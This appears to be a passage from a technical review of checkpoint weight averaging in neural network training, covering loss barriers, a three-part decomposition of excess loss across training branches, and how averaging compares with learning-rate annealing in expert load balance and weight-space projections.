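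When averaging helps little at low noise, the simplest explanation is that there is little noise to cancel. When the noise is too high, the models may end up in separate loss basins with a barrier between them, as Sadrtdinov and colleagues found above a certain learning rate. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar benefit from larger learning rates in a small language model trained with AdamW. But they averaged separately trained models, which are usually further apart than checkpoints from one run, so averaging may start to fail at a different noise scale.

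A quick way to check a window before averaging it is to compute the loss at the midpoint between its oldest and newest checkpoints. If the loss is higher there than at both ends, the window contains a barrier, and averaging it will produce a model unlike any of its checkpoints.

### What one run cannot average away

Even averaging over a long, smooth window does not remove all of the excess loss. In *Trajectory Soup*, Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026) started several branches from one checkpoint, with changes to the data order, learning rate, batch size, schedule or optimizer. They averaged the checkpoints within each branch and then interpolated between the averages of two branches. The interpolated model had a lower validation loss than either average.

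Their analysis splits the expected excess loss of an average of $K$ checkpoints from one branch into three parts:

$$B+\frac{V_{\text{intra}}}{K_{\text{eff}}}+V_{\text{inter}}$$

Here $B$ is the offset of the average branch from the minimum, $V_{\text{intra}}$ the jitter within a branch and $V_{\text{inter}}$ the lasting difference between branches. $K_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of independent checkpoints, at most $K$ if neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other. Suppose $V_{\text{intra}}$ is 0.02 and $V_{\text{inter}}$ is 0.005. Averaging five independent checkpoints cuts their combined contribution from 0.025 to 0.009. Averaging fifty cuts it to 0.0054, and averaging more from the same branch cannot bring it below 0.005.

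Averages from two neighbouring windows can therefore agree even though they share a displacement specific to their run. Only a second branch or training run reveals it. Huang and colleagues report that averaging across branches beats spending the same compute on one longer run, whereas Dremov and colleagues found that four averaged cooldowns did worse than a longer run. The stage of training probably explains the difference. Dremov and colleagues suspected that their model was still underfitting, while Huang and colleagues studied mid-training, where extending a single run had stopped helping.

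### Inside averaged models

These comparisons mostly concern loss, error and benchmark scores, which are a weak guide to whether circuits, features or LLC estimates agree between averaged and annealed models. Image generators are a natural place to look, since Ajroldi and colleagues call EMA indispensable for high-quality diffusion models. Interpretability researchers who study such a model may therefore already be studying averaged weights, and they would need the raw and annealed versions to find out what the averaging changed.

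Tian and colleagues measured how evenly tokens were spread across the experts in their mixture-of-experts model. Each token passes through 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, so with an even load each expert would handle 3.1 per cent of the tokens. In the annealed model, the busiest expert in a layer handled about 5.0 per cent on average and the least used about 2.1 per cent. In the averaged model, the figures were 4.8 and 2.5. Judged by these loads, the experts in the averaged model would appear slightly less specialized. But the averaged branch had also trained at the full learning rate on the 400 billion tokens of new data, and that training, rather than the averaging, may have caused the difference.

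They also projected the weights of one layer onto a plane with t-SNE, a method that places similar points near each other, and saw the annealed weights move towards the region of the merged model. This suggests that annealing the learning rate and averaging weights move a model towards similar weights, but the projection can't show how similar they become, because t-SNE does not preserve distances.
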